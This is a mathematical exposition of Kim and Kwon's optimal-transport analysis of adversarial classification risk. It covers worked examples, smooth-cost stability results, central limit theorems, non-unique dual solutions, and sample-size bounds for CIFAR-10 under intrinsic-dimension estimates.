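With a fixed radius, V_min can be wrong even when the sample distribution nearly matches the true one. Kim and Kwon give an example with three equally likely inputs, each from a different class, at (0,1), (1,0) and (−1,0). Distance is the sum of the absolute changes in the two coordinates, and ε = 1. All three inputs are exactly 1 from the origin, so the attacker can move them all there. No classifier can then get more than one of them right, so V_min = 2/3.

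If the third input moves outward by 1/n, to (−1 − 1/n, 0), its distance from each of the other two becomes 2 + 1/n, too far for the attacker to merge it with either. The attacker can still merge the first two, so V_min = 1/3 for every n, however small the move, but V_min = 2/3 when the third input is at (−1, 0).

Best attacks need not converge to a best attack either. For every n, one best attack merges the first two inputs at (1/2,1/2) and leaves the third alone. In the limit, this attack guarantees an error rate of 1/3, half of what is possible. Kim and Kwon say that the best classifiers also fail to converge. They base this on the best classifier for the original inputs giving each label a probability of 1/3 at the origin. But always predicting label 1 also has a risk of 2/3, so it is optimal too.

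Random sampling can produce the same kind of jump, though not in the three-point example, because sampling never moves those points. Suppose two equally likely classes are spread evenly over two parallel vertical segments of equal length, exactly 2ε apart in Euclidean distance. The attacker can merge each input with the one directly opposite, so V_min(μ) = 1/2. In a random sample, no two inputs are at exactly the same height, so every pair from different classes is more than 2ε apart, and V_min(μ̂) is 0 for every sample size.

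### How a smooth cost removes the jump

Kim and Kwon replace the fixed radius with a cost such as (distance/ε)^p, with p above 1, which already includes the penalty weight λ = 1/ε^p. This removes the jump. V_min is 1 minus the largest clean average of g_Y(X), where the dual solution g_y(x) is the lowest value, over all destinations x', of f_y(x') plus the cost of moving from x to x'. Staying at x gives a value of at most 1, and moving further than ε costs more than 1, so only destinations within ε affect g_y(x). Within ε, the cost rises by at most p/ε per unit of distance, so g_y cannot change faster than that. Moving a third of the mass by 1/n therefore changes V_min by at most p/(3εn), which tends to 0 as n grows. A fixed radius gives no such bound, because its cost jumps from 0 to ∞.

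This argument does not need strict convexity, but Kim and Kwon's uniqueness theorems do. They require the transport cost to be a continuous, symmetric, strictly convex function of x − x' that grows faster than distance and satisfies a condition on its shape. Euclidean distance raised to any power above 1 meets these requirements.

As p grows, the cost tends to 0 for distances below ε and to ∞ for distances above it, but at distance ε it is 1 for every p. When ε = 1, the three inputs are at this distance from the origin. Merging all three at the origin causes two errors and costs 3/ε^p per unit of merged mass, so V_min is the larger of 0 and 2/3 − 1/ε^p.

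| Cost | V_min for ε = 1 | V_min for ε = 1.1 | Steepest slope of g for ε = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 2 | 0 | 0 | 1.8 |
| p = 10 | 0 | 0.281 | 9.1 |
| p = 50 | 0 | 0.658 | 45.5 |
| fixed radius | 0.667 | 0.667 | no limit |

The smooth cost approaches the fixed-radius answer for ε = 1.1, but never for ε = 1. Raising p also steepens the slope, which weakens every statistical guarantee that depends on it.

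### Stability of attacks and classifiers

With these smooth costs, Kim and Kwon prove that best attacks and best classifiers are stable. If a sequence of clean distributions converges weakly to μ, some subsequence of the best attacks converges weakly to a best attack for μ, and some subsequence of the best classifiers converges at every input to a best classifier for μ. The theorem applies to sample distributions because they converge weakly to μ with probability 1 as the sample grows. Villani's stability theorem is similar, but it takes both distributions as given, whereas here the attacker chooses the second one.

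The proof uses the bound on the slope of g. Any sequence of functions that stay between 0 and 1 and share a maximum slope has a subsequence that converges uniformly on bounded regions. The limit function still satisfies the dual inequalities and is optimal, so V_min converges too. The attacks cannot send mass to infinity because no move with a transport cost above 1 is worthwhile.

If each class has a density and the cost is strictly convex, the best attack on μ is unique for any number of labels, and the whole sequence of attacks converges to it. The proof of uniqueness is similar to the one for Brenier's map. If two different attacks were both best, an equal mixture of them would give an optimal plan that splits mass, which these two conditions rule out.

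### Two central limit theorems

Stability gives no indication of how far V_min(μ̂) is likely to be from its limit. Kim and Kwon's first central limit theorem describes its random variation. If the dual problem has a unique solution g, then

√n ( V_min(μ̂) − E[V_min(μ̂)] ) → N(0,σ²), with σ² = Var( g_Y(X) ).

For large n, V_min(μ̂) therefore varies like a sample average of 1 − g_Y(X). The proof replaces one sampled input with a newly drawn one and compares the effects on V_min(μ̂) and on this average. The two effects differ by 1/n times a quantity that tends to 0, because the dual solution for the sample converges to g. *Central Limit Theorems for General Transportation Costs* (del Barrio, González-Sanz and Loubes, 2021) used the same technique for the ordinary transport cost.

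The theorem is centred on the expected sample value, not on V_min(μ), so a confidence interval based on it ignores the bias. In the coin-toss example, V_min(μ̂) is almost always 0, so the interval would be narrow and miss V_min(μ). For ordinary transport, *Distributional Limit Theory for Optimal Transport* (del Barrio, González-Sanz and colleagues, 2025) explains that the bias does not generally shrink fast enough to ignore when inputs have four or more coordinates.

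The second theorem removes the bias by changing the target. It adds random noise, such as Gaussian noise, to the inputs in both the sample and the true distribution. If μ̂_χ and μ_χ are the resulting distributions and the dual solution for μ_χ is unique, then

√n ( V_min(μ̂_χ) − V_min(μ_χ) ) → N(0,σ_χ²).

This theorem is centred on the true value for noisy data. The variance has the same form as before, with g averaged over the noise. The clean distribution also must not have very heavy tails.

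The slope bound implies that V_min(μ_χ) and V_min(μ) differ by at most p/ε times the average length of the noise. For images with 3,072 pixel values, noise with a standard deviation of s per value has a length of about 55s. With p = 2 and ε = 0.5, the bound guarantees a difference below 0.01 only if s is less than an eightieth of one brightness step. The theorem applies to noise that small, but it does not give the sample size n needed for the normal approximation to be accurate.

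### Why uniqueness up to a constant is not enough

In ordinary optimal transport, adding a constant to one price function and subtracting it from the other leaves the variance unchanged, because each distribution has a fixed total mass and the constants cancel. Here, a single random sample also determines how many inputs have each label, so adding a constant a to g_1 and subtracting it from g_2 changes the variance of g_Y(X).

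In the earlier example with one input per class, merging the two inputs has a penalty of 0.4 per unit of merged mass, so the dual solutions are all pairs g_1 = 0.7 + a and g_2 = 0.7 − a with a between −0.3 and 0.3. The formula for σ² gives a², so its value depends on which dual solution is used and can be anything from 0 to 0.09.

In fact, the limit is not normal at all. If a share q of the sample has label 1, then V_min(μ̂) is 0.6 times the smaller of q and 1 − q. Any imbalance in the sample lowers the estimate, and

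√n ( V_min(μ̂) − 0.3 ) → −0.3|Z|, with Z standard normal.

With 100 samples, the average estimate is about 0.276 instead of 0.3. Drawing equal numbers of each label would avoid the error here. In their 2025 review, del Barrio and colleagues describe the same effect for ordinary transport between finite distributions, where several dual solutions can make the limit non-normal.

If the true frequencies are 0.6 and 0.4, the attacker has to leave some label-1 mass unmatched. The attacker gains nothing from an unmatched input, so g_1 = 1 and g_2 = 0.4. The dual solution is then unique, V_min is 0.24, and σ² is 0.0864. With 10,000 samples, the standard error is 0.003.

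For two labels, Kim and Kwon prove that the dual solution is unique if both classes have densities and connected supports, and the best attack leaves some mass unmatched. Unmatched inputs fix g at 1 in one region, and its slope determines its values elsewhere. The result extends uniqueness results for partial transport beyond squared distance. For three or more labels, the central limit theorems assume a unique dual solution.

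### How well the best classifier for a sample generalises

Let f̂ be a best classifier for the sample. Its excess risk is its penalised risk on the true distribution minus V_min(μ). Kim and Kwon prove that

0 ≤ excess risk ≤ 2 max(2,L) W_1(μ,μ̂),

where L is the limit on the slope of g, such as p/ε, and W_1 counts a change of label as a distance of 1. By the Kantorovich–Rubinstein formula, replacing μ with μ̂ changes the penalised risk of f̂ by at most max(2,L) times W_1. The same is true of the best classifier for μ, and f̂ does at least as well as that classifier on the sample.

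The bound therefore shrinks only as fast as W_1 does. Let d now be the number of input coordinates. Using a result from Fournier and Guillin's *On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure* (2013), Kim and Kwon show that the expected excess risk shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/d) if d is at least 3 and the clean distribution has a finite third moment.

Halving n^(−1/d) takes 2^d times as many inputs. For CIFAR-10 images, d is 3,072, and 2^3072 is about 10^925. With all 50,000 training images, n^(−1/d) is only 0.35% smaller than with a single image.

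A better analysis of W_1 would not improve the n^(−1/d) rate in general, because that rate is also a lower bound, up to a constant, for any distribution with a density (Weed and Bach, 2017, *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures*). The excess risk could still shrink faster than W_1. *Sharp Convergence Rates for Empirical Optimal Transport with Smooth Costs* (2021) shows that ordinary transport costs can be estimated faster when the cost function is smooth, for example at a rate of n^(−2/d) for squared distance. Even if this rate held here, halving the error would take about 10^462 times as many images.

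### Whether low intrinsic dimension helps

Real images fill only a tiny part of pixel space. For data with bounded support, Kim and Kwon replace d with any k greater than both 2 and the upper Wasserstein dimension, and add a term of order 1/√n. Weed and Bach introduced this dimension. Covering almost all the probability mass takes more balls as the balls shrink, and the dimension measures how quickly that number grows. For data spread over a smooth surface with more than two dimensions, it equals the surface's dimension, however many pixels the images have.

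Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, estimated the intrinsic dimension of CIFAR-10 from the distances between neighbouring images. Their estimates ranged from 13 to 26, depending on how many neighbours they used.

| Dimension k | n^(−1/k) for 50,000 images | Increase in data needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 0.996 | about 10^925 times |
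| 26 | 0.66 | 67 million times |
| 13 | 0.44 | 8,192 times |

Small differences in the estimated dimension greatly change how much more data is needed. In *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* (2026), estimates for CIFAR-10 birds range from about 16 to 34, depending on the method. These correspond to 66,000-fold and 17-billion-fold increases in data.

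Sensor noise affects every pixel of a photograph, so the dimension of photographs at the finest scale may still be 3,072. But Weed and Bach prove that data close to a low-dimensional set converge at the faster rate until the sample is very large. If the data have a diameter of 1 and lie within 0.01 of a suitable 26-dimensional set, the faster rate lasts until n is nearly 10^40. *Geometry-Aware Optimal Transport* (2026) likewise defines intrinsic dimension for a particular range of sample sizes.

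The constants are a more serious problem. For k = 26, Kim and Kwon's bound multiplies n^(−1/k) by about 1,280, even if the data have a diameter of 1 and L is at most 2. The penalised risk never exceeds 1, so the bound is uninformative until n passes 10^80. Loose constants are only part of the explanation, because W_1 also converges slowly in simulations. *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)* (2021) compared pairs of samples from the same 20-dimensional normal distribution. The true distance was 0, but the estimates were still far from 0 with 10,000 points in each sample.

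Neural networks may need far less data, because the bound covers the best classifier of any kind, including one that memorises the sample. Pope and colleagues trained networks on generated images without an attacker, and found that the networks needed more examples when the images had a higher intrinsic dimension, but that enlarging the images had little effect. Kim and Kwon leave extending their results to neural networks for future work.
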